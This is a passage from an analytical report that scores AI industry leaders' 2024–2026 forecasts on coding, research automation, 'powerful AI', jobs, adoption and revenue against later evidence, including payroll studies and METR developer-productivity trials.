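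If AI does a share *f* of a group's work without taking up any of people's time, the same people get through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. At 90%, they would get through ten times as much. METR cites Anthropic's own statement that AI's overall boost to its research and development is "well short of" a doubling, which corresponds to *f* below a half. Computing power also limits research, so AI's share of coding alone could be higher, but a share anywhere near 90% is hard to reconcile with that statement.

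### A less famous prediction from the same evening

Amodei made another prediction in the same conversation as his code forecast, which made headlines. It concerned ASL-3, one of the levels Anthropic uses to sort its models by how dangerous they could be. A model at that level could let an unskilled person do things with biological, chemical or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology. Amodei said of that level, "We may actually hit that this year."

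About ten weeks later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The prediction was correct if being unable to rule this out is enough, but it remains undecided if the model must be shown to have reached the threshold. Anthropic itself set the threshold and ran the tests.

In his longest-range forecast that evening, Amodei said that within two, three or "maybe four" years, models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. He had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" in this. That puts the date between 2027 and 2029, and the forecast differs from what Anthropic had told the White House four days earlier.

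### "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The submission said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also said, without qualification, that the technology would be built "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. But in a web post about the submission, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If powerful AI has not emerged by spring 2027, the post's prediction will have been wrong, but the submission's could still prove correct until January 2029.

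The post makes the boldest version of the prediction, and its deadline is the nearest. Anthropic defined powerful AI by four properties, and AI has progressed much further on some than on others.

**Nobel-level intellect.** Powerful AI should match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. In mathematics, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is as good as anything a prize-winner might do. In AI research, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in April 2026 about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week closing 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method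 did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In June 2026 Anthropic still saw "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that judgement is a good part of what makes a great scientist. AI has shown Nobel-level ability in mathematics, but it remains unproven across most disciplines.

**Use of every digital interface.** The AI should handle text, audio and video, control a mouse and keyboard, and browse the internet. By the end of 2025 the best model completed nearly three quarters of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. AI clearly has these abilities, but nobody has shown that one system meets the demanding standard of "all interfaces available to a human", so it is fair to call this property mostly met.

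**Long independent work.** Anthropic wanted AI that reasons through complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks" and asks for help when it needs it. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. According to the institute's report, this length has been doubling about every four months. If that continued from April 2026, it would have passed a 40-hour working week in September and would reach three working weeks by April 2027. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for nearly four days. AI has therefore managed hours and, in some settings, days. Weeks are possible by the deadline if a 50% success rate is good enough.

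**Control of physical equipment.** The submission describes this only as an "ability to interface with the physical world" by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Read literally, this is easy, because a model that can write code can send commands to a machine. If Anthropic meant AI that can run a laboratory competently, there is much less evidence that AI can do this. In June 2026 the institute wrote that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can build its own successors.

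The deadline is a few months away, and powerful AI in the full sense has not arrived. The requirement least likely to be met in time appears to be Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. The forecast may still prove less wrong than many outsiders expected in 2025.

Redwood Research worried in October 2025 that Anthropic would be late to admit a mistake about when powerful AI would arrive, instead of revising its predicted date during 2026. When it launched the institute in 2026, Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" over the next two years and wrote that extremely powerful AI was coming "far sooner than many think". It neither repeated nor withdrew the old date there, and the new predictions are much harder to check.

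### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI said it aimed to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey (2025), *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. Altman called both dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reprinted by Ammon News. The Information, drawing on remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported more firmly that OpenAI "expects" to have such systems by those dates.

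On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research "under human direction". Some of that research must be long enough to keep a skilled person busy for "a few days". Three weeks after the announcement, Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *We now have an AI research intern*, 2026).

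Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Time that agents spend on dead ends also counts towards the total.

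The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success generally became more common between January and July. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. These tasks are up to a day's work, well short of the "few days" in the definition. Real interns also need help, so the interventions don't disprove the claim, but it depends heavily on the words "under human direction". Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

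Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and published the result. Altman's October 2025 prediction included no test for what would count as an intern, so OpenAI could choose one after seeing what its systems could do. By OpenAI's definition, the prediction came true on time. If an intern must be able to work independently on a small project for a week and produce a result, the published numbers don't show whether OpenAI built one.

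Another reason to discount this success a little is that OpenAI can put staff and computers behind its own goals, and Altman described these as the "core thrust" of its research programme. Meeting one shows that the company knew what it could build in a year, which is useful knowledge that outsiders lack. It shows less about how well OpenAI's leaders can foresee developments they don't control.

### Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk on 2025

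In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. As a prediction about what AI could do, this was right at least for programming. Claude Code, released as a preview in February, was writing perhaps half of Anthropic's merged code by October. The evidence for other occupations is thinner, and judging whether agents changed companies' output would require evidence about business use.

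The same month, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a "sort of midlevel engineer". One way to test this is to look at open-ended tasks, because Anthropic's report says that beginners carry out tasks someone else has specified, while more experienced engineers receive a goal and work out the approach themselves. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so its success rate in late 2025 was about 26%. Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

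So Zuckerberg's prediction was probably about half a year early. The date is approximate because a separate Claude model judged whether each task had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed over those six months. If a midlevel engineer only has to write good code to a clear specification, 2025 was about right.

Elon Musk, who runs the frontier lab xAI, was much further off. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" the next year. "Smarter" has no agreed test, but it is hard to think of a sensible one that AI passed in 2025. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to propose a better next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20%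 of the time. An AI smarter than any human would have improved on the researchers' wrong turns more than 51% of the time.

### New results in mathematics

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can come up with novel insights. This prediction is the clearest success on the list and was, if anything, too cautious. In 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Three months after the essay, the median LEAP expert thought such a result unlikely even by 2030.

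Altman's prediction can fairly be said to have come true in mathematics, and he didn't specify how many other sciences "novel insights" had to cover. A sceptic could object that the agents answered a question people had posed, and that the deepest insights lie in asking new ones. Anthropic's evidence on judgement supports this objection to some extent. But a standard that excludes solving a famous open problem would also exclude most of what working mathematicians do.

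Insiders have also underestimated AI in smaller ways. In June 2026 Anthropic's institute wrote that tasks taking a skilled person days "could come into range this year", although METR had already measured a task length of at least 16 hours, or two working days. Amodei, who had overestimated AI's share of code in 2025, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had improved about as expected overall, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code", where AI had gone beyond professional level.

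### How the predictions compare

| Prediction | Due | On a broad reading | On a narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Unproven outside software | On time for programming |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI as a midlevel engineer | End of 2025 | About half a year late | On time for well-specified coding |
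| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Unlikely to arrive by the date | Parts of the definition already met |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for software firms, and for engineering work | About a year late for Anthropic's merged code; roughly on time with throwaway scripts |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong | True of some engineers |
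| Amodei, March 2025: a model may reach ASL-3 | End of 2025 | Undecided | On time |
| Altman, June 2025: systems with novel insights | End of 2026 | Unproven in most sciences | On time in mathematics, and beyond what the words suggested |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern | September 2026 | Undecided | On time by OpenAI's definition |

Lab leaders did best when they predicted that a system would be able to do something difficult at all, such as find new mathematics or complete a research task under direction. One success is enough to make such a prediction true. Insiders can also see what their company is building, and in two of these cases the company itself judged whether the prediction had come true.

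Lab leaders were six months to a year or so too early when their predictions required AI to do ordinary engineering reliably. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from almost none to more than 80% in fifteen months, so Amodei was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. The least accurate predictions covered all code or compared AI with any single human. Such predictions fail if AI lags in one large area, and it still lags in several.

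Nine predictions are too few to score as a percentage, especially since most are famous and several are about the same skill, programming. The lab leaders who made them would probably describe the record more kindly. Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a small error in a forecast about the next decade, but a large one in the forecast about 90% of code, which was for six months ahead.

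## Insiders' predictions about jobs, business use and revenue

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This is probably the best-known insider prediction about work. Unlike the predictions about code and mathematics, whether it comes true depends on what employers do with AI as well as on what AI can do.

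### What Amodei predicted, and when it falls due

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives the figures in its reporters' words, not as a direct quotation. The article appeared on 28 May 2025, so the period it describes began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

The US government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so the predicted figure will be easy to check. Showing that AI caused the unemployment will be harder, because the rate also reached 10% in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI.

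The claim about entry-level jobs is much vaguer. No official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", and Amodei didn't say whether a job is eliminated when a firm stops hiring for it or only when the firm lays someone off. He said only that AI "could" eliminate these jobs, and he told Axios that he was speaking out because governments and workers were unprepared. The warning may therefore have been reasonable even if unemployment stays low.

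### Unemployment in late 2026

Eighteen months after the interview, US unemployment was 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year.

Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and thought the country was running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and few layoffs.

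Low immigration explains much of the slow hiring. When few new workers arrive, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, which the economist Dean Baker says is enough when net immigration is close to zero (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that two years of 2.3% economic growth would normally have produced about 155,000 jobs a month. He mainly blames the reversal of immigration policy for the shortfall (Lichtenberg, *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public*, 2026).

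Job losses from AI could be hidden among the people who have stopped looking for work, but not on the scale Amodei described. The labour force is about 167 million people, of whom about 6.7 million are unemployed. Counting all of the million people who left it in the past year as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to about 4.6%. For the rate to reach 10%, roughly ten million more people would have to be unemployed.

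The share of adults in the labour force has also fallen since January 2025, to 61.8%. That is already half the decline that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast by 2030. But they expected much of that decline even with slow AI progress, so the fall so far is weak evidence that AI is pushing people out of the labour force.

### "At least not because of AI"

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in an essay on X that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the essay. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people.

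McCrory's most useful evidence is a comparison of workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. This comparison can reveal job losses that don't show up in national unemployment because other jobs are being created elsewhere. If AI were replacing people, unemployment should have risen more in the first group, but it had not. An Anthropic study in March had found the same for the period since late 2022, although it also found signs that firms were hiring fewer young people in the exposed occupations.

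McCrory's explanation is that Claude does only parts of jobs. The US government's occupational database lists each job's tasks, and no job has people using Claude for all of them. Somebody still has to give it good instructions and notice its mistakes, and McCrory finds that people who know a subject well get more out of Claude. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), McCrory added that future models may replace more labour than today's.

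According to the headline on Lichtenberg's article, McCrory explained why Amodei "was wrong". That goes too far, because McCrory described the labour market up to mid-2026 and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. McCrory also made his own forecast, that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now", which can be checked in July 2027. People at Anthropic have therefore given at least two different forecasts about jobs.

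### How much time is left

Amodei's defenders can fairly reply that most of the period his prediction covers remains. Suppose someone gave the prediction a 50% chance in May 2025 and thought that, if it came true, unemployment was equally likely to first pass 10% in any month from May 2026 to May 2030. By the end of November 2026, only six of those 48 months had gone by without this happening, so their confidence should fall only to about 47%.

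That calculation treats the rise as a sudden event. Unemployment usually climbs for months before it reaches 10%, so a flat rate is somewhat stronger evidence against the prediction than the calculation suggests. Unemployment would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year from now on to get from 4% to 10% by May 2030, though recessions have raised it much faster than that. Axios described the change as coming "gradually and then suddenly". Little change in 2026 would fit that pattern, but so would almost any figures before 2030, which makes it hard to test.

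Lichtenberg traces several changes in Amodei's emphasis while his prediction awaits an outcome. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. By June he was arguing that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. A 2026 Anthropic policy paper says that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities continue to advance. None of these statements withdraws the original prediction or gives it a new date.

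### Altman's own verdict

Sam Altman has been more willing to admit a mistake. At a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in May 2026, he said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and was "delighted to be wrong". He added that the risk might still materialise. In August he said "We've all been too ambitious" about how fast change would come, as TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports.

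Altman's verdict can't be checked against an earlier prediction, because he cited none with a number and a date. His company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him reasons to sound reassuring about jobs. Still, people seldom volunteer that they were wrong to impress investors, and his account matches what an outsider remembers.

That outsider is Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, Furman told McCrory about a conversation a few years earlier with leading experts at a frontier lab. They had extended their charts to show what AI would be able to do by 2026, and Furman had rolled his eyes. AI met their expectations and even surpassed them. But the experts had also told Furman that certain jobs would basically be gone by now, and those jobs still exist. Zhao's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* gives a Chinese transcript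 of the exchange.

This account is one person's memory of an unnamed lab, and the experts might remember it differently, but McCrory accepted the description. He said that researchers had predicted capabilities quite well, and he gave economists' usual explanation for the lag, which is that earlier technologies took decades to spread. Large companies also have to reorganise their data before AI can use it, which is costly and may bring little return at first.

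### Are firms hiring fewer young people?

The best evidence for Amodei's view concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with workers of the same age in other occupations.

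The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* follows millions of workers up to June 2026. It estimates that employment of young people in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do their tasks rather than to help with them.

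The 19% gap measures employment in the exposed occupations relative to the less-exposed ones, not the share of jobs that have disappeared. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and grown to 110 in the less-exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put it at about 89 in the exposed ones, a fall of about 11%. Some of the young people who would otherwise have worked in the exposed occupations will also have found work in others.

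Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would still be well short of half. The November 2025 version of the study, using data up to September 2025, found a relative decline of 16%. If the two figures are comparable, the gap grew by about three percentage points in nine months. At that pace, it would reach about 35% by May 2030, though faster progress in AI could widen it more quickly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the occupations were already diverging before generative AI arrived. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

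On the other side, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for harm to employment where they thought it would be easiest to see. New graduates look for work each summer, and their unemployment rate is then nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that 2026 might be the first summer in which enough firms used AI for the effect to show. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare June to August 2026 with the previous four summers.

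Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. A household survey reaches only a limited number of graduates aged 22 to 25, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a small effect.

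The two studies can both be right. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer but now works in a shop adds to the gap in the payroll records without being unemployed. AI may therefore be changing which jobs young people get without yet changing how many of them have one. That would be a loss for the graduate, but much less severe than the "bloodbath" in the headlines.

Other evidence is mixed. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, and AI may be part of the reason. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by Highfill and Samuels, found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the payroll study suggests. This result weakened when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

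### How well firms predicted their own use of AI

Amodei's jobs forecast assumed that firms would adopt AI quickly. The US Census Bureau has been asking firms every two weeks whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels used the answers from 2023 to 2026 to check firms' predictions.

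One study compared the share of firms that expected to be using AI in six months with the share that reported using it six months later, both for the whole economy and for separate industries. These outside forecasts came from firms that buy AI, so they are not direct evidence about insiders' predictions. They do show how hard adoption is to predict, even for the people who decide on it.

Firms at first overestimated how quickly their use of AI would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, a business technology site. For a short period after that, use grew faster than firms expected. More recently, their expectations have been close to actual use. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in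 the second quarter of 2026.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of no more than two percentage points. A two-point error is large for the early years, when few firms used AI. Figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that use rose from about 6% to about 10% of firms in a single year before the Census Bureau changed its question. Two points is a third of that 6%.

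Comparing national shares also hides individual mistakes. If one firm plans to adopt AI and doesn't, while another adopts it without having planned to, the two mistakes cancel out in the national figure. In late 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions" instead of only in producing goods or services. Reported use almost doubled, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

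Recent predictions haven't been accurate for every industry. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, firms in finance and professional services, which include law and consulting, adopted AI faster than they had predicted. Amodei singled out these industries in his warning.

Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in those firms' industries. Industries where firms wanted to offer new products tended to see faster productivity growth. In industries where firms wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to output did not fall significantly compared with other industries. The data are coarse and AI was far weaker then, but the result is a reason not to treat an employer's plan to automate as a forecast of job losses.

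### Use, profit and growth in 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on whether firms are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the Census figure had reached a quarter of firms.

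Employees report more AI use than firms do, though much of it is occasional. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

Fewer firms report a financial result. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Altman's January 2025 prediction was partly about agents materially changing what companies produce. Most companies still saw no effect on profit a year later, so that part was wrong for companies in general.

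So far, AI has raised economic growth mainly through companies' spending on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman estimates that data-centre construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The spending is far larger, but much of it goes on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' GDP. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs similarly expects AI investment to add only 0.2 percentage points to measured growth in 2027.

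Insiders expect the larger gains to come from using AI, but those are harder to see in the data. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". McCrory, who is more hopeful, told the Harvard forum that, judging by how people use current models, AI could raise annual growth in output per hour by 1.8 percentage points as it spreads over the next decade. By his figures, output per hour grew 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic. Even if AI caused all of that 0.4-point increase, it would be less than a quarter of the gain he thinks is possible.

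### Revenue, where insiders guessed too low

Insiders have more reason to be careful when they predict revenue, because investors fund their companies partly on the basis of those predictions. In September 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected to take in $11.6 billion in 2025. It took in about $13 billion, so the forecast was roughly a tenth too low.

Anthropic also underestimated its revenue, and by more. The Information reported in February 2025 that the company's central forecast for the year was $2.2 billion. Its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year in January, over $5 billion in August and about $9 billion by December. Those rates imply a total of $4 billion to $5 billion for the year, about twice the forecast.

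The people who answered AI Digest's survey also expected only about half of the revenue that the labs were earning by the end of 2025. Lab leaders' predictions about jobs were too bold, while their companies' revenue forecasts were too low. One possible reason is that missing a revenue target does a company more harm than being wrong about unemployment. A company that promises $2 billion and earns $4 billion pleases its investors, while one that does the reverse may struggle to raise money again. Companies also have some control over revenue, since they set prices and decide how many salespeople to hire.

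Rising revenue shows that customers think AI is worth paying for, but it's a poor measure of how many people use AI. A programmer whose agents use $600 of computing a day, as the median OpenAI researcher's did in August 2026, would cost an employer about $150,000 over 250 working days. That equals a year's revenue from 625 people who each pay $20 a month. Sales can therefore double because a few thousand programmers start running agents all day, even if most offices use AI no more than before. A firm's spending on AI also doesn't show that it gets its money back, and many firms are still experimenting.

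### The driverless-car precedent

An earlier group of AI developers has a longer record of predictions. In the 2010s, executives at technology and car companies predicted when driverless cars would carry the public, and all the dates they gave have passed.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, which began as Google's car project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
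| Mark Fields of Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford never launched them, and its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017: a large-scale robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless public rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
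| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

These predictions are famous, and a complete list would probably make the industry's record look better. Brin's prediction also looks more accurate if read loosely, because Google's cars were already carrying some members of the public in 2017, with a safety driver.

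By late 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. People who concluded from the missed dates that driverless cars would never work were also wrong. The service took eight years to arrive instead of the five Brin predicted, and six years later it still covers only some cities.

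Part of the delay came from rare situations. A car that can handle ordinary streets may still fail at a burst water main or when a policeman directs traffic against the usual flow, and a company can't remove the driver until the car handles nearly all such situations. Waymo still encounters them. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone, and the company then paused freeway rides across the country.

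AI may spread through offices much faster than it spread through taxis, because a chatbot that drafts contracts doesn't need a fleet of vehicles or a permit for each city. But like Waymo, a law firm that wants to replace its junior lawyers with AI needs software that is reliable in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. Otherwise it has to keep paying someone to check the contracts.

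## Do insiders judge AI's effect on their own work correctly?

Answers about how much time AI saves account for more of the gap in implied growth between Anthropic staff and US adults than any other answers do. If the staff overestimate how much time AI saves them, their implied growth is too high.

Time savings are hard to judge from experience because a programmer who does a task with AI doesn't know how long it would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate AI's effect by choosing at random which tasks people do with AI, then comparing the average times with and without it.

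### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran an experiment at METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the best tools of February to June 2025. Together they worked on 246 tasks of about two hours each, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took.

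| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made. The developers reported their own time on each task, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI.

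None of the developers took part as lab staff, and the trial doesn't show how much AI was helping people at Anthropic or OpenAI. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them less, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier labs, and the rest were academics. Their forecast and the economists' were both badly wrong, so the trial isn't evidence that insiders judge time savings worse than outsiders do.

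The measured slowdown is out of date because it concerns tools from before agents wrote most of Anthropic's code. The gap between perceived and actual time savings is more likely to have lasted. On the logarithmic scale that Korinek and colleagues use for time saved, the developers' error was about 0.40, almost as large as the median US adult's answer of 0.44. If Anthropic staff made an error of the same size, a 60-minute task that they think takes 15 minutes with AI would actually take 22. The median adult's answer implies about 39 minutes, so most of the gap between staff and the public would remain. However, the trial can't rule out that people who report larger savings also make larger errors.

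### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any speed-up.

By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150) on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

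Time had also become harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

Epoch AI studied code changes in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of the days people contributed, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. This is evidence of very large speed-ups on some days. But the method counts the full time needed to write every change without AI, including changes that nobody would have thought worth that time.

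Developers can also judge their own speed correctly but misjudge their team's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These problems don't necessarily cancel the gains, because a rare problem can triple and still do little harm. But much of the burden falls on reviewers, and the developer who wrote the code may not notice it.

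### What Anthropic's engineers report

In 2025 Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. METR (2026) reports 132 respondents. The form, *Claude at Work Survey*, included the question "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" The answers ranged from getting less done than before to getting over 100% more done in the same time.

Anthropic reports that staff used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%. Both figures were two to three times what staff recalled for a year earlier. The survey's top answer for productivity had no upper limit, so an engineer who thought Claude had doubled their output and one who thought it had increased it tenfold could look almost the same in the results. The survey also began by asking for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged staff from telling their employer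 that its product didn't help them.

Staff also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Suppose an engineer used to produce 100 units of work and now produces 150, of which 60%, or 90 units, involve Claude. About 24 of those 90 units would not have been done without Claude, which leaves 126 units of the kind of work the engineer would have done anyway. By this rough calculation, about half of the 50% gain consists of extra tasks that are useful but were not worth the time they would have taken without Claude.

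Anthropic has since put shorter staff surveys in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. METR notes that fewer than 20 people answered the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack, its internal chat system. According to The State of AI, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without AI.

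In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, which is closer to a junior researcher's job than a senior one's.

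### From faster tasks to faster progress

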